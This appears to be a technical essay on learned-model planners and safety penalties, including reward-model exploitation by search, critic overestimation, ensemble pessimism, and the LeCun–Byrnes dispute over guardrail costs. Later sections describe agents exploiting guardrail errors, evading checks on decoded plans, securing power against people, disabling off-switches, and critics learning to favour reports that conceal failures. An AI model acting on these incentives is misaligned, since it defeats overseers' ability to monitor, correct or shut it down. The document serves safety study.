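Opryshko and colleagues compared their method with the penalty on unfamiliar behaviour. For each gridworld, they took a policy trained on the true reward, a safe policy from the initial training and a policy that exploited the fault. They then checked whether any penalty weight λ would give the policy trained on the true reward the highest penalised score. With the χ² penalty and policies that acted at random 5% of the time, such a weight existed in 60% of runs in the corridor, 40% with the supervisor, 30% with the tomatoes and none in the remaining gridworld. A penalty strong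 enough to suppress the exploit often suppressed the improvement as well. They ranked three existing policies and didn't train new ones under the penalty, so the result doesn't rule out a useful compromise between them.

The check has no effect on a mistake already in the agent's values. Opryshko and colleagues mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to keep collecting boosts instead of following the track. If the reward model has learned that boosts are worth points, MCVL will accept experience that leads to more of them. The cleaning robot has the same problem. Its reward model rewards fast work and subtracts nothing for a broken blue vase, so when the robot breaks one, the reward matches the prediction and the robot stores the step without a check.

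## Value estimates in situations the planner has rarely seen

A penalty can fail to steer the planner even when the penalised feature matches the harm exactly, because the planner relies on learned estimates of reward and cost. These estimates tend to be accurate for states and actions that resemble the training data but can be far off elsewhere. Coverage means how well the data represent the states and actions on which an estimate is later used.

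Random errors in value estimates can lead the planner to choose a bad plan, even when some estimates are too high and others too low. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highest either because it is good or because its estimate is too high.

### How picking the best plan selects errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and each estimated value has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors roughly cancel across all the plans, but the planner picks the plan with the largest positive error. It therefore overestimates the value of that plan by about 3.2 on average.

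This excess grows slowly with the number of plans, from 2.5 for 100 plans to 3.9 for 10,000. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximation σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and N is the number of plans. For 1,000 plans it gives 3.7, a little above the exact figure. The excess is proportional to σ, so doubling the errors increases it more than searching ten times as many plans.

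Now add a penalty with λ = 5, and let each predicted cost have its own independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in the penalised score is the value error minus five times the cost error. Its standard deviation is

√(1² + 5² × 0.5²) = √7.25 ≈ 2.7,

so the winning plan is overrated by 3.2 × 2.7, or about 8.7. Most of this comes from the cost estimate. On average, the winner's value is 1.2 too high and its cost is 1.5 too low, which is three times the typical cost error. If every plan had a true cost of 2, the chosen one would appear to cost only 0.5.

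| λ | Standard deviation of the score's error | Winner's score too high by | Winner's value too high by | Winner's cost too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 32.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Raising the penalty weight λ doesn't change the cost estimates, but it makes the planner's choices depend more on the errors in them. When the plans' true costs differ, a larger λ also favours plans with lower true costs. If the true costs varied as much as the errors, about half of the apparent reduction in cost would be real at a very large λ.

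Qu and colleagues point out that a planner overestimates the value of the plan it selects even if its model is right on average about every plan, an effect Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. The resulting loss depends only on the errors for the chosen plan and the best plan. If e is a plan's estimated value minus its true value, the chosen plan's true value can fall short of the best plan's by at most e(chosen) − e(best), because the chosen plan has the highest estimate. Average accuracy over all plans is therefore a poor guide to how well a planner will choose. In an experiment from *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), noise affected a single belief that determined which goal the agent should head for. The agent walked into a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, and the model's total prediction error did not indicate that this would happen.

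Poor coverage makes the selection worse, because errors are larger for unfamiliar plans. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 plans are familiar, with an error of 0.2, and the other 100 are unfamiliar, with an error of 1. Suppose the true value of every unfamiliar plan is also 1 lower than that of the familiar plans. The highest score is about 0.6 among the familiar plans and about 1.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner picks an unfamiliar plan in about 99% of searches.

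### When a harder search gives a worse result

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested this selection effect on simulated robots. They trained networks on comparisons of short clips to estimate reward, then used a planner to search for plans with high estimated reward. The planner predicted states with the real simulator, so only the learned reward could make it misjudge a plan. It started from a policy that imitated demonstrations, and a temperature setting determined how strongly it favoured the highest-scoring plans.

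In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The imitating policy alone scored 898 points and always succeeded. With a reward network trained on 500 comparisons labelled by a program, a gentle search scored 707 and opened the drawer in 18 of 20 runs, while a hard search scored 504 and opened it in 11. With 300 comparisons labelled by a person, a gentle search scored 851, while a hard search scored 216 and never opened the drawer. A hard search with the true reward scored 1,090, so the search did not cause the failures. In one recorded failure, the planner lifted the robot's hand into a part of the workspace that was absent from the training data.

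The usual accuracy checks did not reveal the problem. The network trained on human labels agreed with 97% of the comparisons held back for testing. The network trained on 500 program labels agreed with 88%, but its scores for the planner's own candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true scores. Bakshi and Bose conclude that developers should test a learned reward on the plans the planner will consider.

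More search can also help. When the task was to open a window, searching hard improved the result even though most of the states were outside the labelled data. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that used different search methods with the same learned models. All of them overestimated their results, by between 2 and 2.6 points. When the planners looked further ahead, the purely gradient-based one overestimated the most, but only by a small margin. The paper found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did. Most of the overestimation probably came from the critic, which was trained to lean towards high values.

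Jia and colleagues offer a way to tell whether a planner needs more search or better estimates. Their planners look for actions whose predicted outcome is close to a picture of the goal. When a planner fails, the researchers score a known solution the same way. If it scores better than every plan the planner tried, the search was too small. If it scores no better than the failed plan, the estimates caused the failure.

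On a task of pushing a block into position, the search was too small in 17 of 20 failures, but on a set of robot-arm tasks the problem was the estimates. Jia and colleagues tested how well the distance to the goal picture separated successes from failures on the arm tasks. It scored 0.94 on real outcomes but 0.54 on predicted ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the model, a robot that carried out an average of similar demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new arm tasks. When the model chose among the demonstrations, the robot solved at most 87.

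### Overestimation in TD-MPC2

A TD-MPC planner relies on its critic to estimate the value of everything after the short rollout. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the discounted return that its policy network earned over 100 episodes.

| Task | Dimensions of the action | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
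| Humanoid sliding task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid run | 61 | 2,159% |

For the humanoid run, the estimate was almost 23 times the actual return. These figures are for the policy network acting alone. The full agent also plans, which usually increases its return, so its estimates were probably less inflated relative to its actual return.

Adding the same amount to every plan's value wouldn't change the planner's choice. Multiplying every value by the same factor could change it only if there is a penalty. In the delivery example from the beginning, the robot left the crowded corridor at about λ = 9.7. If its scores were inflated by 231% and its risk estimates were accurate, it would leave only at about λ = 32. A weight that an operator had tuned on accurate values could therefore be much too small.

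Lin and colleagues trace the overestimation to a mismatch between two ways of choosing actions. The planner chooses the actions that the agent carries out, so the training data contain the results of those actions. But the critic's training target for a step is

r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the action that the policy network would take next. If the planner rarely takes that action, the data contain little evidence about its value. The policy network, meanwhile, learns to prefer actions with high estimated values, including those the critic overestimates. An inflated estimate then enters the target for the previous step. If each update adds an error of just 0.1 in the same direction, the total error settles at 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.99.

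A world of six states, two of them end states, illustrates the problem. The agent knows all the rewards but overestimates the value of one end state. It plans one step ahead. When it starts on the left, planning leads it to a reward of 10, so it never visits the overestimated state and never corrects the error. When it starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse end state. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have gone to the overestimated state straight away and learned that its estimate was wrong.

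An agent ordinarily corrects an overestimated value by acting on it and receiving less reward than it predicted. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent that uses a planner may not do this often enough, because the errors accumulate during training and the planner's behaviour drifts further from the policy's. To address this, they reward the policy network for choosing actions that the planner took in the past. This more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on a set of humanoid movement tasks. On two tasks, a policy that only imitated the planner's past actions did almost as well, which suggests that most of the improvement came from staying close to the data.

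Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in a different agent, MR.Q, which learns a world model to improve its internal representation of states but doesn't normally plan with it. When they let it plan the way TD-MPC2 does, its performance fell on 16 of 17 tasks, although its world model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. Planning made its critic overestimate values on nearly every task. They compared the critic's estimates with the return of the full agent, including its planner, so this result doesn't depend on measuring the policy network alone.

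Planning helped TD-MPC2 on 12 of the 17 tasks and hurt it on the other five, where it continued to overestimate values heavily. This is a correlation, but it fits the explanation that overestimated values cause the search to choose worse plans.

The size of the effect also varies between experiments. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) repeated the measurement on a task in which a simulated dog has to run. Early in training, TD-MPC2 overestimated values by less than Lin and colleagues had found, and by the end it underestimated them. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the mechanism may be more complicated than steady overestimation.

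### Errors that the agent never corrects

A penalty can create a similar trap for risk estimates. Suppose a robot can use a short route worth 10 or a long route worth 8, and λ = 50. The short route has a 2% chance of a collision, so its correct penalised score is 10 − 50 × 0.02 = 9, and the robot should use it. If one of the robot's first five trips on the short route ends in a collision, which happens about 10% of the time, the robot estimates the risk at 20%. The route's score falls to 0, and the robot switches to the long route. It then collects no more data on the short route, so the estimate stays at 20%.

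The opposite error, underestimating a risk, is corrected only through harm. If the true risk were 20% per trip, the robot would still have a 33% chance of making five trips without a collision. It would then consider the route safe and keep using it until it hit something. An agent that learns only from its own experience therefore tends to go on overestimating some risks, and to discover that it has underestimated others by causing accidents. When the harm is catastrophic or very rare, the correction comes too late or not at all.

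Even a correct high estimate of risk may not last once the agent stays away from a hazard. Further training on other states can erase the estimate, as it can with the state-by-state multipliers that Zhang and colleagues studied, and the agent may then return to the hazard.

Some planners also train on actions the agent never executes. Evers and colleagues describe an earlier system, BMPC, that replans from stored states with its latest networks and trains its policy to imitate the new plans. This keeps the policy up to date. But if a new plan exploits an error in the critic, the policy learns to copy it, and because the agent never executes that plan, no new experience reveals the mistake.

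### Pessimism as a second penalty

Pessimism lowers a value estimate in proportion to how uncertain it is. The score becomes

estimated value − β × uncertainty,

where β is a weight like λ, but for uncertainty instead of harm. For a cost critic the sign is reversed, because the cautious choice is to assume that the cost is higher than estimated.

Pessimism helps only if the planner can measure which estimates are more uncertain, because subtracting the same amount from every plan would not change which one it picks. In the example with 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar plans, suppose β = 3 and the planner is given the typical size of its errors for each kind of plan. It subtracts 0.6 from each familiar plan's estimate and 3 from each unfamiliar plan's. It then picks an unfamiliar plan in fewer than 1% of searches, down from 99%.

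Two methods from 2020 made this idea standard in offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't gather more to correct its mistakes. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the world model's uncertainty from each predicted reward, so simulated paths lose reward when they enter unfamiliar situations. Conservative Q-learning instead trains the critic to lower the values of actions that the policy might choose and raise the values of actions in the data, so an action keeps a high value only if the data support it.

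A common way to measure uncertainty is to use an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where there is plenty of data, but each extrapolates differently where there is little, so their disagreement indicates uncertainty.

Chang and colleagues train ten critics and use the lowest estimate, both in the critics' training targets and in the planner's scores. This also penalizes disagreement. If the critics' errors are independent and Gaussian, the lowest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below their mean. The table shows this reduction for different numbers of critics, and how the agent's score changes compared with using ten. With ten critics, the agent scored 1.54 on Gym (five simulated robots), 0.81 on the DeepMind Control Suite, and 0.58 on HumanoidBench (tasks for a humanoid with jointed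 hands).

| Critics | Reduction, in standard deviations | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 1.16 | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

The penalty also mattered in the search itself. The score fell by 0.33 on Gym and 0.19 on HumanoidBench when the planner used the critics' average estimate instead of their lowest. Chang and colleagues prefer this approach to making the policy imitate the planner, because the planner's choices keep changing during training. Their agent scored 0.58 on HumanoidBench, while Lin and colleagues' agent scored 0.44.

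Evers and colleagues give uncertainty an explicit weight:

J = Q̂ − βσ̂.

Q̂ is the average estimate of a plan's return. The system has two critics and four networks that predict the next state, which makes eight combinations, each with its own estimate. σ̂ is the standard deviation of the eight estimates divided by √8, so with β = 10, the penalty is about 3.5 times the standard deviation. The paper acknowledges that σ̂ is smaller than the real uncertainty, because dividing by √8 treats the eight estimates as independent even though they share networks.

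The penalty applies only when the system plans again from stored states to produce targets for the policy. The agent never executes these plans, so experience can't correct them. When the agent acts, its planner uses the ordinary score. On a humanoid walking task, penalty weights of β = 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 were tested. The best result came from β = 10, and 30 was worse but still better than no penalty.

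### High costs on transitions the model got wrong

A robot can also wait until its model makes a mistake before penalizing an action. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) introduced a planner called CMAX that compares the result of each action with the model's prediction. If they differ, CMAX leaves the model unchanged but raises the cost of taking that action in that state again, from at most 1 to the number of states in the problem. It then looks for another way to the goal.

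In one example, a robot crosses a grid in which some squares are icy. The model doesn't include the ice, so it predicts that a step to the side will move the robot one square, when it moves two. After slipping, the robot avoids that move. In another, a robot arm tries to lift an object that is heavier than the model assumes. Once the arm reaches the limit of its strength, the planner looks for a path that doesn't lift the object as high, without needing to work out the object's true weight.

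Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot will reach its goal in at most |S|² steps, where |S| is the number of states. If the planner can search the whole problem before each move, the limit is |S|(|X| + 1), where |X| is the number of state-action pairs that the model gets wrong. For a grid of 100 squares with 10 such pairs, the limits are 10,000 and 1,100 steps. The proof assumes that the robot always has a path to the goal that avoids every transition it has found to be wrong, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the only way across the grid is over the ice.

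When a problem has too many states to list, the planner also penalizes the same action in nearby states, within a radius the designer chooses. This keeps the robot from repeating the mistake a few centimetres away, but it may also rule out moves that the model predicts correctly.

Unlike ensemble disagreement, this penalty is based on a mistake the robot has observed. The robot therefore has to make each kind of mistake once, which is acceptable for slipping on ice in a grid but not for driving off a cliff.

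### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

Networks in an ensemble learn from the same data, so they can make the same mistakes. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement between their five reward networks understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

Shared errors also make averaging less effective. In the example with 1,000 equally good plans, averaging five critics with independent errors would reduce the winner's overestimate from 3.2 to 1.4. If 81% of the variance in each critic's errors were common to all five, the overestimate would fall only to 3.0. The critics would also agree fairly closely, so a penalty on their disagreement would miss most of the error.

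Bakshi and Bose tried a cautious planner that subtracted one standard deviation of the ensemble's disagreement from its average score. On the drawer task with 500 program labels, a hard search with this penalty earned 801 instead of 504 and succeeded in all ten runs. With the human labels, it earned 261 and opened the drawer in only one of ten runs. They suggest that the penalty works when the planner reaches states that the networks overrate to different degrees, and fails when the networks agree on the wrong plan.

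This is especially dangerous for a harm detector or cost critic. If the training data contain no examples of a kind of harm, every network in the ensemble may confidently predict a cost of zero. Pessimism then adds nothing to the estimate, and the planner treats the harmful plan as safe.

They also tested a planner that limits how hard it searches. They measure the strength of a search by s, which is 0 if all candidate plans count equally and √(N/k − 1) if the planner averages the best k of N plans. When the reward estimate's errors have a standard deviation of σ across the candidates, the true gain from searching can fall short of the predicted gain by at most σs. This bound ignores the effect of averaging the plans' actions. The measure s is the square root of a chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues also use in their penalty on unfamiliar behaviour.

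Selecting plans less aggressively is safer against the worst possible errors. Suppose a planner has 256 candidates whose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best one scores about 2.8 above the average, but s is about 16, so a gain from picking it is guaranteed only if σ is below about 0.18. If the planner averages the better half of the plans, the predicted gain is only 0.8, but s is 1, so a gain is guaranteed for any σ below 0.8.

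The planner still needs a value for σ. Bakshi and Bose estimate it by checking how often the learned reward correctly ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans. If it does no better than chance, the planner doesn't search at all. When they ranked these pairs by true reward, the planner opened the drawer in every run, including with the networks trained on human labels. But when the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the pairs, the check could not reveal a mistake that the person and the network shared. The planner then relied too heavily on the network and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs.

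### When the unfamiliar plan is better

Pessimism penalises unfamiliar plans even if they are safe. In the earlier example with β = 3, an unfamiliar plan might really be better than every familiar plan by 2. The penalty of 3 outweighs that advantage, and the planner rejects the plan about 85% of the time. Without pessimism, the plan would usually have scored higher than every familiar plan.

The critic may undervalue such a plan even before any penalty. Spieler and Behnke took a version of TD-MPC2 that had learned the dog-running task without a planner, and used its critics to evaluate a much better runner's actions. The critics greatly underestimated the better runner's return and predicted almost the same value for every episode, apparently because their training data included no running that good. A version trained with a planner made smaller errors, probably because the planner's random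 sampling had led it to try a wider range of actions. If an agent undervalues good actions because they are missing from its training data, lowering its estimates for unfamiliar actions makes it even less likely to try them.

In tests with TD-MPC2's search method, the critics' disagreement had a correlation of 0.68 with the size of their error across episodes of the same task. Its correlation with return was stronger, at −0.88, so high disagreement was a better sign of a low return than of a large error in the value estimate.

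They also added an uncertainty penalty to two existing planners without retraining them. At each step, they subtracted the product of 0.01, the mean of the critics' estimates, and the standard deviation of those estimates. The table shows average scores over eight tasks in each set. One humanoid task, Reach, has its own row because its scores are much larger than the rest.

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
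|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| HumanoidBench, without Reach | 150 | 133 | 289 | 370 |
| Reach | 5,037 | 399 | 4,125 | 2,279 |

With the same weight, the penalty helped BMPC on most of the humanoid tasks but badly hurt both planners on Reach, in which the robot has to touch a point with its left hand. The formula may be partly responsible, because both the mean and the standard deviation grow with the size of the rewards. If a task's values are 20 times as large, the penalty is 400 times as large. Each result comes from only three trained agents, and several of the smaller differences are within the variation between agents.

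The formula would cause another problem if an operator applied it to values that already include a penalty for harm. These values can be negative, and when the mean is negative, the mean times the standard deviation is negative too. Subtracting that product raises the score, so the planner would prefer the more uncertain of two harmful plans.

Other experiments found the same mix of benefits and drawbacks. Evers and colleagues tested their penalty on eight tasks and found that it helped only on those that can end early, for instance when the robot falls over, so they switch it off for the others. Chang and colleagues conclude that taking the lowest estimate over the whole ensemble isn't necessary on the DeepMind Control Suite, where rewards are smoother and episodes don't end early. Caution may help more when episodes can end early because a robot that falls loses all its later reward, so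 overestimating a bad action does more harm than missing a good one. None of Spieler and Behnke's tasks could end early, which may help explain why their penalty did so little for TD-MPC2.

This makes β as hard to choose as λ. An operator who cares about harm would want more pessimism where a mistake can't be undone, but ensemble disagreement measures how unsure the networks are, not how bad the outcome could be.

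Collecting data on the plans that the planner favours directly addresses the lack of coverage. Bakshi and Bose had 500 labels for the drawer task. They trained a reward network on half of them, let the planner search with it, and used the other half to label the resulting behaviour. A hard search with the retrained network scored 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, higher than the imitating policy's 898 and about the same as with 2,000 ordinary labels. The arm was simulated, so its failed attempts did no damage. For a robot among people, the data would have to come from a simulator or supervised trials, because the behaviour that most needs labelling is behaviour that the planner wrongly rates as good.

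## The dispute over guardrail costs for more capable agents

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to steer much more capable agents in a similar way. They would plan with a learned world model and choose the plan with the lowest cost. Some of the cost terms would act as safety guardrails. His critics doubt that these terms would keep an agent safe if it acts in the open world and can think of plans nobody has tried.

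### LeCun's cost module

LeCun described the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its parts resemble those of a TD-MPC planner. The online post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* summarises the design, whose main modules are:

- A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data.
- A world model predicts the states that would follow from possible actions.
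- An actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- A cost module calculates that cost. It has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and a trainable critic that estimates the intrinsic cost still to come.
- A configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

In simplified form, the cost of a state s is

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + TC(s),

where each ICᵢ is one term of the intrinsic cost, uᵢ is the weight that the configurator gives it, and TC(s) is the critic's estimate. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so a guardrail term is a penalty term and its weight uᵢ plays the part of λ. LeCun suggests that the configurator might change only these weights, which would make the agent easier to predict and control.

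LeCun's paper proposes many cost terms, which Byrnes (2023) quotes at length in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A robot's cost would rise when its battery ran low, it overheated or it handled a dangerous tool. The cost would fall when the robot stood up, met a new situation, received praise or saw that people nearby were happy. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that learning can't make the agent drift towards bad behaviour. The paper also calls for guardrail terms, but doesn't specify what they would measure or how the configurator would learn to weight them.

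### Why LeCun expects control by design

In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls for systems that are safe by design. He contrasts them with language models, which developers make safe through further training (fine-tuning). LeCun and Manyika (2026) write in *Learning Abstractions* that fine-tuning can cover common questions, but some prompts will always be unlike the training data. LeCun makes this point about wrong answers, not dangerous ones, but the same gap could affect safety training.

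A planner chooses its actions by searching, so it can apply a guardrail to a new plan even if nobody trained it for that situation. But the planner still has to predict the plan's results correctly, and the guardrail has to assign them the right penalty.

*Safety Implications* adds that if people could decode the world model's states, they could check a plan for catastrophic results before the agent acted on it. It warns that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to predict and avoid these checks.

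LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta. The company promises on its website that its systems will be "controllable and safe" and will plan "subject to safety guardrails". The site has no test results or explanation of how the guardrails work. In a 2026 lecture at Brown, LeCun described world models as crucial to systems that can take safe actions, according to Brown University (2026). He told Manyika that even if AI systems become better than people at solving individual problems, people will still be their "boss" and decide what they work on.

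In October 2026, LeCun dismissed the fear that AI will escape human control. He said in Seoul that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that AI will improve too gradually for one system to take over suddenly (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"*). He also has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained them (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*), but none of these remarks explain how to write a guardrail cost.

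It does fit one reader's impression in the comments on *Safety Implications*. After reading part of a 2019 exchange between LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, this reader concluded that LeCun thinks less about giving an agent exactly the right goal than about safeguards that let people recover when it behaves badly. Another reader called his approach empirical and iterative.

### Byrnes's argument

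Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to safe AI, but only if someone solves the problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost. He has to guess how LeCun would build the social terms. He imagines people watching video from the robot's camera and rating each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether people nearby are happy and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers fix it permanently inside the intrinsic cost. His argument has five steps:

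1. Nobody knows how to write these social terms directly in code, so at least some of them have to come from a network trained on human judgements.
2. That network will have to judge situations far outside the ones people labelled.
3. The critic will have to estimate the intrinsic cost of plans far outside the agent's experience.
4. The agent searches for plans with low estimated cost, so its own search will look for the errors in both networks.
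5. No known method makes a neural network reliable on inputs that are both very unfamiliar and selected to exploit its errors.

Byrnes concludes that the agent would probably end up with strange aims that nobody could predict. To illustrate an error in the fixed network, he imagines an agent that gets a low cost from watching films of happy people. It starts editing its own films and finds that certain textures lower the cost far more than any real scene. To illustrate an error in the critic, he imagines an agent that can invent new technology. If the critic badly underestimates the cost of an unprecedented plan, the agent will see that plan as a brilliant solution.

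The two kinds of error have different consequences. In an invented example, a harm occurs after the rollout ends, so the agent has to rely on the critic's forecast of it. The guardrail network should give the harm a cost of 10.

| Plan | Task cost | Correct guardrail cost | Network's cost when it happens | Critic's forecast | Total the agent compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
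| Harm that both networks recognise | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Harm that only the critic misses | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Harm that both networks miss | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent prefers either of the last two plans to careful work. If it carries out the plan whose harm only the critic misses, it incurs a cost of 10, and the critic can learn to forecast that cost next time. If both networks miss the harm, the agent incurs no guardrail cost even after the harm occurs. The critic's forecast of 0 was correct, so further experience won't change that forecast.

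Skade, another writer on AI alignment, argues that a critic trained on human feedback learns the feedback's mistakes. Suppose reviewers approve 60% of reports that admit a failure and 90% of reports that hide one well. The critic that best predicts approval will score the honest reports at 0.6 and the concealing ones at 0.9. More feedback from the same reviewers will make these estimates more precise but won't correct the bias toward concealment.

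Byrnes also objects to some of the terms LeCun lists. If low battery charge raises an agent's cost, and people might refuse to recharge it, the agent has a reason to secure its own power supply. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. An agent may need curiosity to learn, and removing these terms wouldn't be enough anyway, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid interference.

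He thinks the terms in LeCun's paper would almost certainly produce an agent that wants to kill people, though he finds it easy to think of improvements. His more modest claim is that nobody has proposed an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect a safe agent.

One commenter asked why people, who also have built-in drives, don't have the same problem. Byrnes replied that he wasn't sure what would happen if people became vastly more intelligent and could invent every possible technology. He guesses that the brain's equivalent of an intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of simplified code, but nobody knows what they are.

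LeCun doesn't appear to have answered Byrnes directly. His claim that AI will improve gradually comes closest to a reply, since gradual progress would give people time to find and fix faults. Byrnes doubts that finding this fault would be enough to fix it. Developers who had a small agent that reliably exploited its own cost module would still need a way to make the module's networks robust, which is the unsolved problem in Byrnes's fifth step.

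### What the cost module takes as input

A commenter pointed out that Byrnes had described the wrong input to the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design. The intrinsic cost receives the state of the world that the perception module estimates or the world model predicts, not raw video. A detector in a TD-MPC planner would similarly receive a latent state.

Byrnes agreed that this might make the fixed network's task easier, because the latent state could already separate a real person from a picture of one. But he thought it would make labelling harder. A latent state may represent both what is happening and how the agent interprets it. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label might depend on which of these the agent is attending to, and people can't read that from a list of numbers.

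He also saw a conflict between a world model that keeps learning and an intrinsic cost that never changes. Suppose one number in the latent state rises when someone is in pain, and the intrinsic cost rises with it. If further training moves that information to other numbers, the intrinsic cost will still be computed from the wrong numbers.

Another commenter proposed training separate networks to translate latent states into readable text. They also suggested slowing the world model's learning so that the rest of the system, and people's understanding of it, could keep up. For example, the model's upper levels might change little over any five-year period. Slower learning would reduce the conflict but give up much of the benefit of a world model that learns.

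LeCun and Byrnes also differ on what an agent should do when it is unsure. LeCun told Manyika that future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are. An agent that is uncertain about an action's outcome, he said, should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. This would find many of the critic's errors, but if the outcome were a serious harm, the agent would cause it before learning to avoid it. Byrnes sees some promise in the opposite approach, a penalty on unfamiliar plans, but he expects the obvious versions to cripple the agent's ability to learn and do research.

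### How far existing planners test the argument

Experiments with planners support parts of Byrnes's argument on a small scale. They show that search can find a network's errors but doesn't always do so. Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening robot, whose reward network learned from human judgements, did worse when it searched harder, and Lin and colleagues found large errors in TD-MPC2's critic. But a harder search helped on the window task, and Spieler and Behnke found no overestimation by the end of training.

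Qu and colleagues' driving planner is evidence for LeCun's side, because a penalty based on its learned detector reduced collisions with pedestrians. But the researchers knew what harm they wanted to prevent and could stage examples of it in a simulator. An operator could do the same for a factory robot that might crush someone's hand, but not for harms that depend on technology nobody has invented yet.

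Experiments with these planners don't test the most important premises. None of the planners could invent a new kind of plan in Byrnes's sense, because they combined motor commands or driving manoeuvres over a few seconds. A more capable agent would search more widely, but it might also have a better world model and a more accurate guardrail, and the experiments don't show whether its search would improve faster than its model and guardrail. There is also little evidence on whether agents resist being switched off. Some agents in gridworlds disabled an off-switch, but the designers had put the switch there and made disabling it one of a few possible moves.

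### Editing the value function directly

In a 2023 article, Byrnes set out a tentative scheme, which he revisits in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). Developers would wait until the agent had learned a concept such as human flourishing, then edit the critic to give that concept a very high value, instead of writing a better reward.

Byrnes gives the analogy of a person who hears someone they greatly admire call the moon wonderful. The person comes to value the moon, and then also moon posters, moon missions and anything else that involves it. As a rough model, Byrnes treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. An agent that valued human flourishing highly enough would then prefer plans in which it saw human flourishing.

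To find the concept, developers might record which parts of the network become active when someone in a video says "human flourishing". They would then raise the value attached to that pattern and perhaps set all other values to zero. As in the two-branch example, a one-time change would wear off if the critic kept learning from an unchanged reward. Byrnes would therefore either stop updating the critic or prevent updates from weakening the new value or creating another as strong.

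He raises several objections himself:

- The recorded pattern might stand for a person saying the words, not for the thing they describe. Developers would have to check when else it became active.
- An agent that places no value on anything else might neglect to charge its battery. If it relearned values for useful steps like this, they could eventually compete with human flourishing.
- Developers would have to make the edit after the agent had understood the concept but before it was able and willing to resist.
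- The agent might try to stop people from changing in ways that no longer matched its idea of a human.

Another objection is that the agent might persuade itself that people were flourishing. Byrnes replies that the agent's current values would lead it to reject a plan to deceive itself, just as a person who loves the moon wouldn't choose to believe that a paper disc on the ceiling was the moon. One reader answered that people do something like this all the time, for instance when they avoid every conflict and call the result harmony. Someone who already mistakes avoiding conflict for harmony will also use that mistaken standard to decide whether to change their mind.

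In 2023, Byrnes had no strong reason to believe that the scheme would work or that it would fail. By 2025, he was more pessimistic.

### Correcting an agent's desires too much or too little

His 2025 article distinguishes two kinds of learning. Learning the name of a capital city changes a person's beliefs, while trying a new activity and enjoying it changes their desires. In an agent, training the world model corresponds to changing beliefs, and training the critic corresponds to changing desires.

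Training the critic brings the agent's goals closer to the reward, including the reward's mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, enough training pushes the agent towards forcing people to approve. In the table above, further training removes the errors that only the critic makes but leaves the harm that both networks miss.

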